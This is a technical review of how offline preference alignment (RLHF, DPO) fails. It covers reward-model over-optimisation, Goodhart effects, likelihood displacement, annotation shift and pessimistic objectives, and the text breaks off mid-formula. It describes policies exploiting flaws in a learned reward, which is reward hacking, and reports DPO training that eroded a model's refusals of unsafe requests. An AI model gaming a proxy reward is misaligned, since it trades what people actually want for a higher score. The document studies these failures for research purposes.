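# Reward-model over-optimisation and robustness to annotation shift in offline preference alignment

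## How models are trained offline on preference comparisons, and what can shift

Developers build a chat assistant by training a language model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then adjusting it using human judgments about which of two answers is better. This last stage is called preference alignment. In its offline form, developers collect the judgments once and train on that fixed set.

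The score a model learns from preference comparisons only approximates what people want, and training that pushes the score too high eventually makes the responses worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A separate problem arises when the annotators differ from the model's eventual users, or when the comparisons misrepresent what the annotators value. The two problems can look the same from the outside because both make responses worse, but fixing one may not fix the other.

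### From comparisons to a score

A language model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before preference training, usually one that has just been trained to imitate example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the reference policy produces two responses to each prompt and a human annotator picks the better one. Each record in the preference data therefore holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label.

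To turn choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number nobody observes, and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

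Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change its predictions. Comparisons can therefore reveal the gap between two responses to a prompt but not the absolute reward of either, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The model also reduces disagreement between people to a single number. If 73 of 100 annotators firmly prefer one answer and 27 firmly prefer the other, it assigns a reward difference of about 1, the same as if every annotator were unsure and chose the first answer 73% of the time.

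A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. Write y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the data, is

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 1 contributes a term of 0.31 to this average, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 1.31.

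### Optimising the score with a brake

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to produce high-scoring responses without straying far from the reference policy π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that π generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises this difference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually maximises the objective. The whole procedure, including training the reward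 model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For any given reward the problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π_r, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π_r, so π_r maximises the objective.

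The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales. If two responses' rewards differ by 1, training multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Because a response is a long string of tokens (words or pieces of words), even the larger change requires only a rise of about 3 per cent in the probability of each token in a 300-token response.

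### DPO and the implicit reward

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, and the reinforcement-learning stage is costly and often unstable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both by running the solution backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The Z term is the same for both, so it cancels. Now put the policy under training in place of π_r, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy:

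L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ) ]

The expression β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], known as the implicit reward, replaces a separately fitted reward model. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative when training has made it less likely. Each gradient step raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

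Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this change of variables can represent every reward function, up to differences that do not affect Bradley–Terry preference probabilities, so DPO loses no expressive power. However, it gives up direct control over most of the policy's output, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in each recorded pair. The loss does not directly constrain the probability of either response, or of responses that do not appear in the data.

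β also does a slightly different job here. Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ in 73 per cent of many repeated judgments. DPO then aims for a gap of 1 in implicit reward, and a smaller β means the policy must move further from the reference policy to express that same preference. Most datasets, though, hold one label per pair, so the recorded preference is 100 per cent and no finite gap minimises the loss. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case where each response belongs to a single pair and the policy can adjust every response freely. There β can slow the drift towards an extreme solution but cannot change where it ends. With a finite, explicit reward, by contrast, β is a real brake.

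### What "offline" means

Usage of the term "offline" varies. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) classifies algorithms by where their training responses come from. An offline algorithm takes them from a fixed dataset, while an online algorithm samples them from the policy as it changes. RLHF with PPO is online by this definition, even though no person sees the new responses. The paper also notes that PPO's reward model learns from the same fixed comparisons that DPO would use.

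"Offline" training is best defined as training in which nobody gathers new labels on the policy's own outputs, because labels matter more than samples in determining how far a learned score can be trusted. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same way. Under this definition, DPO is offline, and so is PPO against a frozen reward model. In the fully online setting defined in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), the current model generates new responses at each round, and the newly labelled pair joins the dataset. The new labels can expose errors in the score that offline training would leave in place.

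### Over-optimisation is not ordinary overfitting

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the usual definition of over-optimisation, which is that optimising too hard against a learned reward model eventually hinders the true objective. They present it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The learned score is called the proxy reward, and the score an experimenter treats as the truth when measuring results is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation is training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the term more narrowly, only when the true reward falls as the proxy rises, though they also describe plateaus as part of the problem.

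This definition fits DPO less well, because DPO has no separate proxy score to plot. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede that reward hacking is not well defined for such methods. They instead track response quality against KL divergence and look for the same rise and fall. One can also treat the implicit reward as the proxy, since the loss optimises it.

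Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on fresh data of the same kind. A held-out test set catches overfitting but can miss over-optimisation almost entirely. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 5 points to responses that open by praising the user's question, and scores every other response 0. If the reference policy produces such an opening once in 10,000 responses, only about 2 held-out pairs in 10,000 contain the flaw, so it can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Yet even with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the exact solution multiplies the weight of those responses by e^10, or about 22,000, so that they make up roughly two-thirds of the optimised policy's output.

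Huang and colleagues describe over-optimisation as "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon" because the data record only how annotators judged the reference policy's responses, while training also depends on how they would judge responses the new policy has not yet produced. Theorists measure this gap with coverage coefficients. Their standard way of handling it is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data.

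### Prompts, responses, labels

A preference dataset comes out of a process with three parts, and Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as a product. In slightly more general notation:

P(x, y₁, y₂, label) = μ(x) · ν(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(label | x, y₁, y₂)

The factor μ is the distribution of prompts, and ν is the distribution of response pairs for a given prompt. Kim and colleagues assume that both responses are drawn independently from one policy. The factor p is the annotation distribution, which gives the probability that annotators prefer each response in a pair. Any of these distributions can differ between training and use.

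Prompt shift is a change in μ. A company collects comparisons on questions about cooking, and its customers then ask about tax.

Response shift is a change in the responses to be scored, with the prompts held fixed. For example, suppose annotators compared short, plain recipes, but the trained model now writes long ones with headings and tips that no annotator judged. Unlike the other shifts, this one is caused by training itself, because learning changes the policy's responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats it as built into the offline problem, because the labelled responses come from the model used to collect the data rather than the ideal model that training is meant to reach.

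Annotation shift is a difference between the annotations used to train a policy and the judgments people later use to assess it. For example, professional cooks might label the training recipes and prefer terse ones, while the home cooks who use the model would choose, from the same pairs, the recipe that explains each step. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) list region, demographic group, language and cultural change over time as the usual sources of such differences.

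An experimenter can sometimes change one factor and hold the others fixed. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) created a prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators labelling both. To create a response shift, they kept one dataset's prompts, generated new responses with a different model, and had GPT-4 label them under the dataset's original protocol.

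Kim and colleagues argue that the label factor deserves the most worry. They reason that uncertainty about prompts and responses should shrink as data accumulate, while labels remain noisy however many are collected, because people are subjective and inconsistent and automated judges make errors. But they treat random inconsistency and systematic difference as the same problem. Repeated labels will average out one annotator's wavering between two answers, but if the annotators as a group want something different from the users, collecting more labels from the same annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

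Outside controlled set-ups, the factors tend to be correlated. Often the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers to it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on such data may learn that jargon is good in general, although the data only reflect experts' preferences. If lay users later ask the same questions, the prompts will resemble those in training, but the labelling rule will have changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest assigning prompts to annotators at random, which would break the link between who asks and who judges, though annotators would still disagree with one another.

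### Misleading data with every label intact

Annotation shift can mean that the labelling rule changes, as with the two groups of cooks, or that the rule stays the same and only the selection of labelled pairs is skewed. These two cases need separate treatment.

Suppose the longer summary won in 600 of 1,000 labelled pairs. Discarding 500 of those 600 leaves 500 pairs, and the shorter summary won in 80 per cent of them, although no label has changed. A model trained on the remaining pairs could learn to favour brevity in itself. Fisch and colleagues deliberately introduce a length bias in this way, by choosing which labelled pairs enter the training set.

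In the product above, this kind of selection changes ν but not p, provided each pair has one fixed label, as it does when a single scoring model always picks the response it rates higher. Human annotators may label the same pair differently at different times. Keeping a pair because of the label it received then changes how frequent that label is among the remaining pairs, so the annotation distribution in the training set also shifts, even though nobody edited a record.

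The skew can also arise without anyone selecting on purpose. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) describe a model that must choose between two hotels. In the training pairs, the hotels' ratings correlate with their street numbers, so street numbers help to predict the labels even though the labels are right. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways DPO comes to rely on such a feature, using a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in features of the response. The irrelevant feature may differ on average between preferred and rejected responses, so that it predicts the label directly, or it may predict the label because it correlates with a feature that does matter. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same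 distribution does not remove the reliance.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can establish that an objective must fail, or cannot fail, but only under stated conditions. Huang and colleagues, for instance, assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward, and a guarantee of that sort does not cover users who judge by some other reward.

In experiments with a simulated annotator, a large reward model replaces people, labelling the training pairs and later scoring the results. Gao and colleagues adopted this design because human labels cost too much to collect in the quantity they needed, and Aouad and colleagues also use it, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the annotator. The experimenter can measure the gold reward at every stage of training. Because the same model labels the pairs and scores the results, the labelling rule cannot change between the two. A decline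 in such an experiment is therefore evidence about learning from limited data and about response shift, but it cannot show that a method would still work if the annotators changed.

The cleanest tests of that question plant a known fault in the annotations. Fisch and colleagues skew the selection of pairs by length, while Kim and colleagues change the labelling rule itself by reversing preferences at a chosen rate. In both cases the experimenter knows the size of the fault and has a judge that the fault does not affect, so comparing objectives trained on the same faulty data shows which of them handles the fault better. The judge can still be biased in other ways. For example, the reward model that Fisch and colleagues use to score the results gives higher scores to longer summaries. These tests also don't show how closely a length bias or random reversals resemble the ways in which real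 groups of people disagree.

Tests that train a reward model on one human-labelled dataset and evaluate it on another come closest to real use but are the hardest to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that its datasets differ simultaneously in their prompts, the style and source of their responses, and their labelling policies. If a reward model loses accuracy between these datasets, the drop alone does not identify which difference caused it.

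## Theory of why optimising a learned preference score fails

Two separate mechanisms can make a policy worse while its learned score improves. The first, error amplification, can happen with any learned score. Optimisation multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a rare response that is mistakenly scored too high can come to dominate the output. The second is specific to DPO and similar objectives, whose loss leaves the probability of most responses undetermined. It can make the policy worse even when every label is correct.

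### How optimisation amplifies errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by

w_r(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / E_{π₀}[exp(r/β)]

The multiplier averages 1 under π₀. To find the average of some other reward g under the optimised policy π_r, one can therefore average g · w_r under π₀, which makes the change due to training a covariance:

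E_{π_r}[g] − E_{π₀}[g] = Cov_{π₀}(g, w_r)

Let r be the proxy reward and g the gold reward. The identity gives the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy in terms of only the reference policy's responses and their scores under r and g.

It also explains why quality can rise before it falls as β decreases. When β is large, w_r is close to 1 + (r − E_{π₀}[r])/β, so the gain is roughly Cov(g, r)/β, which is positive whenever the two rewards tend to rise together across ordinary responses. When β is small, almost all the weight falls on the responses with the highest proxy rewards, so the gain depends on how good those few responses are. Quality can then fall if the reward model overrates them, even if it is accurate on ordinary responses.

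Now write δ = r − g for the error in the proxy, and π_g for the policy that optimises the gold reward directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the proxy-trained policy falls short of π_g by

E_{π_g}[g] − E_{π_r}[g] = Cov_{π₀}( g, w_g · (1 − e^{δ/β} / E_{π_g}[e^{δ/β}]) )

An error that is the same for every response cancels out, but an error δ that varies between responses enters through the factor e^{δ/β}, which grows exponentially with both δ and 1/β.

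Suppose one response has probability 0.001 under the reference policy, a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1, while every other response has a reward of 0 for both. After exact optimisation, the bad response has probability of about 0.007 at β = 0.5, 0.13 at β = 0.2 and 0.96 at β = 0.1. The average true reward falls to about −0.007, −0.13 and −0.96.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap itself as growing exponentially, but this holds only until the bad response becomes common. The gap then levels off because the loss cannot exceed the range of the gold reward. Rarity also gives only limited protection. In the example, the bad response makes up more than half of the output at β = 0.145. If it were a thousand times rarer, it would still do so at β = 0.072.

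A small change to the example produces the full rise and fall. Let half of the other responses have a reward of 0.5 on both measures, so that the proxy is right about everything except the one bad response:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.97 |

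In both versions of the example, the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.063. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in gold reward is at most the product of this error, the standard deviation of the gold reward, and a constant. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute reward. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the constant is about five billion, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

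The error can also be large because of which pairs the annotators saw. Suppose they compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding any amount M to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting M from the reward of every refusal does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, but it multiplies the odds of helping over refusing by e^{2M/β}. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that annotators should also record how strongly they prefer a response. Comparing helpful answers with refusals would also help, because under the Bradley–Terry model repeated labels on such pairs reveal the size of the offset.

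The formulas hold whatever the source of the error. If professional cooks label the data and home cooks judge the results, δ includes the difference between the two groups' rewards, and optimisation amplifies that difference.

These results apply to a policy that solves the objective exactly, which real training does not produce. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated that the largest possible gain in the optimised reward was 2.76. The best runs reached 2.08 with PPO and 2.12 with GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, reached 2.72 with N as high as 10,000. They proved their result on the gap between proxy and gold rewards but did not test it experimentally.

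Developers can use the covariance formula to estimate the possible gain before training, and about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough in the paper's tests. But a response with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the rare errors that matter most at low β.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the example, the bad response's proxy reward was limited to 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with no such limit. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^{−at}.

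For any heavy-tailed reward, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy puts a small probability, c/t, on responses whose reward exceeds t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses increases. With a heavy tail, this product goes to zero as t grows and c stays fixed.

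For instance, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the total probability of errors above 10,000 to 0.001 adds more than 10 to the average error and produces a KL divergence of about 0.02. Raising the total probability of errors above one million to 0.00001 adds just as much to the average error but produces a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the error exceeded t with probability e^{−t}, the first change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

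If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. A KL penalty cannot exclude these policies, because on average they barely differ from the reference policy. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty's weight, β, goes to zero.

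The negative result shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase the reward and the KL divergence together. A bounded reward rules out this kind of failure.

Their measurements showed little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model scored unusually high. Giving the highest-scoring one a probability of 1 per cent would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and both models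 are small by current standards, so these tests do not rule out heavy tails elsewhere.

If errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. But selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings the average true reward back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors.

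Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two further cases of dependence between the true goal and the error, again selecting for high proxy values rather than training with a KL penalty. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, selection keeps improving the goal, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy disappears among the selected cases. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had called this harmful outcome a strong Goodhart's law, and used "weak" for cases where further optimisation is merely useless. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail weight alone does not determine how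 much harm optimisation does. The rare-response example needs only a high score on a bad response, not a heavy tail.

### Why DPO's loss has degenerate solutions

Error amplification applies to DPO too, because each policy it produces is the exact optimum for that policy's own implicit reward. DPO has the additional problem that its loss leaves much of the implicit reward unspecified.

Fisch and colleagues prove this for the simple setting mentioned earlier, in which each response belongs to a single pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. No finite gap in implicit reward minimises the loss there, and since no two pairs share a response, every gap can grow at once. Their Proposition 1 states that, at every global optimum and for any β above zero,

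π(y⁺) · π₀(y⁻) / ( π(y⁻) · π₀(y⁺) ) → ∞

By Corollary 1, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, a policy is globally optimal exactly when the total probability of the dispreferred responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses that are not in the data.

When the two responses in a pair are equally likely under the reference policy, the loss on that pair for a given β depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the trained policy. For example, policy A might give y⁺ a probability of 0.5 and y⁻ a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while policy B gives them probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The ratio is a million in both cases, so the two policies have the same loss at every β. But policy A produces the preferred response half the time, while policy B almost always produces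 a response that no annotator has seen.

A separate reward model avoids this freedom because, once it assigns finite rewards, the exact solution fixes the probability of every response, including those outside the data. Those probabilities can still be badly wrong, as the rare-response example shows. As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation, which trains the policy to match the finite gaps between a reward model's scores.

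In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating DPO as a logistic regression. The unknowns are the values of log π − log π₀ for every possible prompt and response. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two of these values, and there are far more unknowns than comparisons. Lowering both log-probabilities in a pair by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to responses that are not in the training data.

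Their smallest example has three responses and no prompt. One annotation prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and none includes y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any trained policy that does the same minimises the loss. This includes policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1). Because the annotations conflict, the best gap between y₁ and y₂ is zero rather than infinite. The trained policy can therefore favour unseen responses without increasing the loss, even when the preference pairs overlap and the best gap is finite.

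### Whether training reaches them

Fisch and colleagues assume that the pairs are disjoint, which is fairly realistic because most datasets hold few labels for each pair. Policies also have far more parameters than there are pairs.

The assumption that every response has its own parameter is less realistic. It allows the degenerate policies to exist, but gradient descent from the reference policy does not lead to them in this setting. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A DPO step on one pair raises the score of y⁺, lowers that of y⁻ by the same amount and leaves every other score unchanged, so the probability of y⁺ rises at every step. With many disjoint pairs, the scores of the preferred responses keep growing while those of unseen responses stay fixed, so the unseen responses eventually lose nearly all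 their probability.

When responses share parameters, preference training can make the preferred response less likely and shift probability to a response that is not in the training data. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which gives each word a single score and ignores word order. Suppose such a policy has a vocabulary of five words with equal scores and is trained to prefer "the soup is hot" to "the soup is cold". The shared words cancel, so training raises only the score of "hot" and lowers only the score of "cold". The preferred sentence starts with a probability of 0.0016, which increases slightly at first. By the time the score of "hot" has risen by 5, the sentence's probability is below one in a million, and "hot hot hot hot" has a probability of 92 per cent.

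At β = 0.1, this state corresponds to an implicit-reward gap of 1. The DPO loss is minimised at exactly that gap when annotators prefer the first sentence 73 per cent of the time, so in this model the collapse can happen without unanimous labels or an infinite gap. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability moves towards responses that repeat whichever word most distinguishes y⁺ from y⁻. They also show that the preferred response tends to lose probability faster when the two responses are similar.

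Real language models account for word order and context, but they also share parameters between responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, using preferred and dispreferred responses of one token each. The probability of the preferred token dropped by at least 0.21 in every case. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose.

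Their explanation is based on how a language model computes probabilities. The model represents the context and each possible next token as vectors, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the context vector. Training moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels. The remaining direction may point more strongly towards a third token than towards the preferred one, even if the third token has the opposite meaning.

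The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses.

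A smaller experiment by Rafailov and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a recurrent neural network to imitate one preferred sequence, then applied DPO and two related objectives to a single pair. All three moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

The remaining assumption is that training runs to convergence, but developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data. Stopping early helps only if quality declines late in training. Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with weak KL control often performed best after a quarter of a single pass and then got worse. Damage can therefore begin well before convergence, though this finding does not show how much of it comes from probability moving to unseen responses.

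### When a falling likelihood is harmless

The probability of preferred responses often falls during training, an effect Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses towards zero. But some decline is expected even when training goes well.

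Developers often fine-tune the reference policy π₀ on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is therefore approximately −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π). This value starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy π changes, because no policy assigns a higher average log-probability to samples from π₀ than π₀ does.

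Perfect optimisation of the gold reward would also make some preferred responses less likely. The exact solution lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z, a kind of average reward that gives more weight to the best responses. If annotators compared two mediocre answers, the better one should lose probability to good answers that nobody compared. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's log-probability, to a first approximation, only if the response wins comparisons more often than the current policy implies. A response that won in one record can therefore also lose probability because it usually loses, or because the policy already implies too high a win rate for it.

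When DPO lowers the probability of a preferred response, the effect on the model's behaviour depends on which responses gain probability. When Razin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to other ways of writing the same word, such as "yes" in lower case. The DPO loss would have been the same if the probability had shifted to harmful answers instead. On a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that as the likelihood of the preferred summaries fell, the policies at first won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, but past a certain point they won fewer.

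## Theory of conservative objectives when the annotators stay the same

A conservative objective penalises a policy for shifting probability to responses about which the preference data contain little information. The KL penalty is meant to do this, but it can still let a rare, overrated response dominate the output. Several groups have proved that other conservative objectives avoid this failure, but their proofs all assume that people later judge the policy by the same reward that produced the training labels.

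### Coverage coefficients

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the average, over the responses π generates, of its probability ratio to the reference policy:

C(π) = E_π[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and exceeds 1 for any other. On a single prompt, a policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 2 if the reference policy gives that answer half the time, and 1,000 if the reference policy gives it once in 1,000 responses. The coefficient grows quickly with response length. If a policy makes every token of its own 300-token responses 1 per cent more likely than the reference policy does, the coefficient is about 20, and at 3 per cent it is about 7,100.

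The coefficient matters because it limits how much worse a reward model can become when the policy changes. Let e(x, y) be the error in the learned reward. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |e| ] = E_{π₀}[ (π/π₀) · |e| ] ≤ √( C(π) · E_{π₀}[e²] )

because the average of (π/π₀)² under π₀ is C(π). Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences in reward, since comparisons reveal only differences.

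The bound can be almost exact. In the earlier rare-response example, where the bad response had a probability of 0.001 and an error of 2, the policy optimised at β = 0.1 has a coverage coefficient of 915, and its average error and the bound both come to 1.91. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 6.4, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio and so stays small despite the change that made the reward model unreliable.

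Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, π̂ the policy that training produces, and π* any policy to compare it with. If training simply maximises the learned reward, the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) depends on the reward error under both policies. Since we don't know beforehand which policy will be π̂, a guarantee has to allow for the largest C(π) among all candidates. Theorists call this an all-policy guarantee. A single-policy guarantee depends only on C(π*). It ensures that π̂ will do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Since C(π₀) = 1, it also implies that, with enough data, training will not leave the model much worse than it started.

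The difference can be very large. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has probability one half, while another candidate policy always gives an answer whose probability is one in a million. The coefficients are then 2 and 1,000,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient.

### Pessimism with linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, obtained a single-policy guarantee by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ of known features φ(x, y) of each response, with unknown weights θ. They compute an estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood. For the pessimistic version, they also keep every other θ that fits the labels almost as well as θ̂, and choose the policy whose worst average reward over that set is highest.

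The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in the directions the data determine well and wide in the others. Write v for the average features of a policy's responses, relative to some baseline, and Σ for the matrix that adds up the squared feature differences in the training pairs. The worst reward in the set is then

⟨θ̂, v⟩ − ρ · √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid. Suppose 10,000 training pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and nothing else, and 100 pairs differ by one unit of humour and nothing else. The penalty for a unit of humour is ten times the penalty for a unit of accuracy, so a policy that turns to jokes needs a much larger estimated gain to be worth choosing.

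Huang and colleagues report that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also showed that PPO and DPO have only all-policy guarantees in this linear setting. The pessimistic bound also has the advantage of measuring coverage by features rather than whole responses, so a joke that nobody compared can still count as covered if annotators compared similar jokes.

This theory does not transfer directly to language models, because nobody has a fixed list of features in which the reward for long texts is linear, and the set of neural networks that fit the labels about equally well is too complex to search.

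### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues penalise the coverage coefficient itself instead of describing the set of plausible rewards. Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under π₀ and therefore equals (C(π) − 1)/2.

With this penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. That defeats the step in DPO that recovers a reward from a probability ratio, because many different rewards would lead to the same zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL divergence back in. Write z for the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). The combined penalty is β times the average under π₀ of

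f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z

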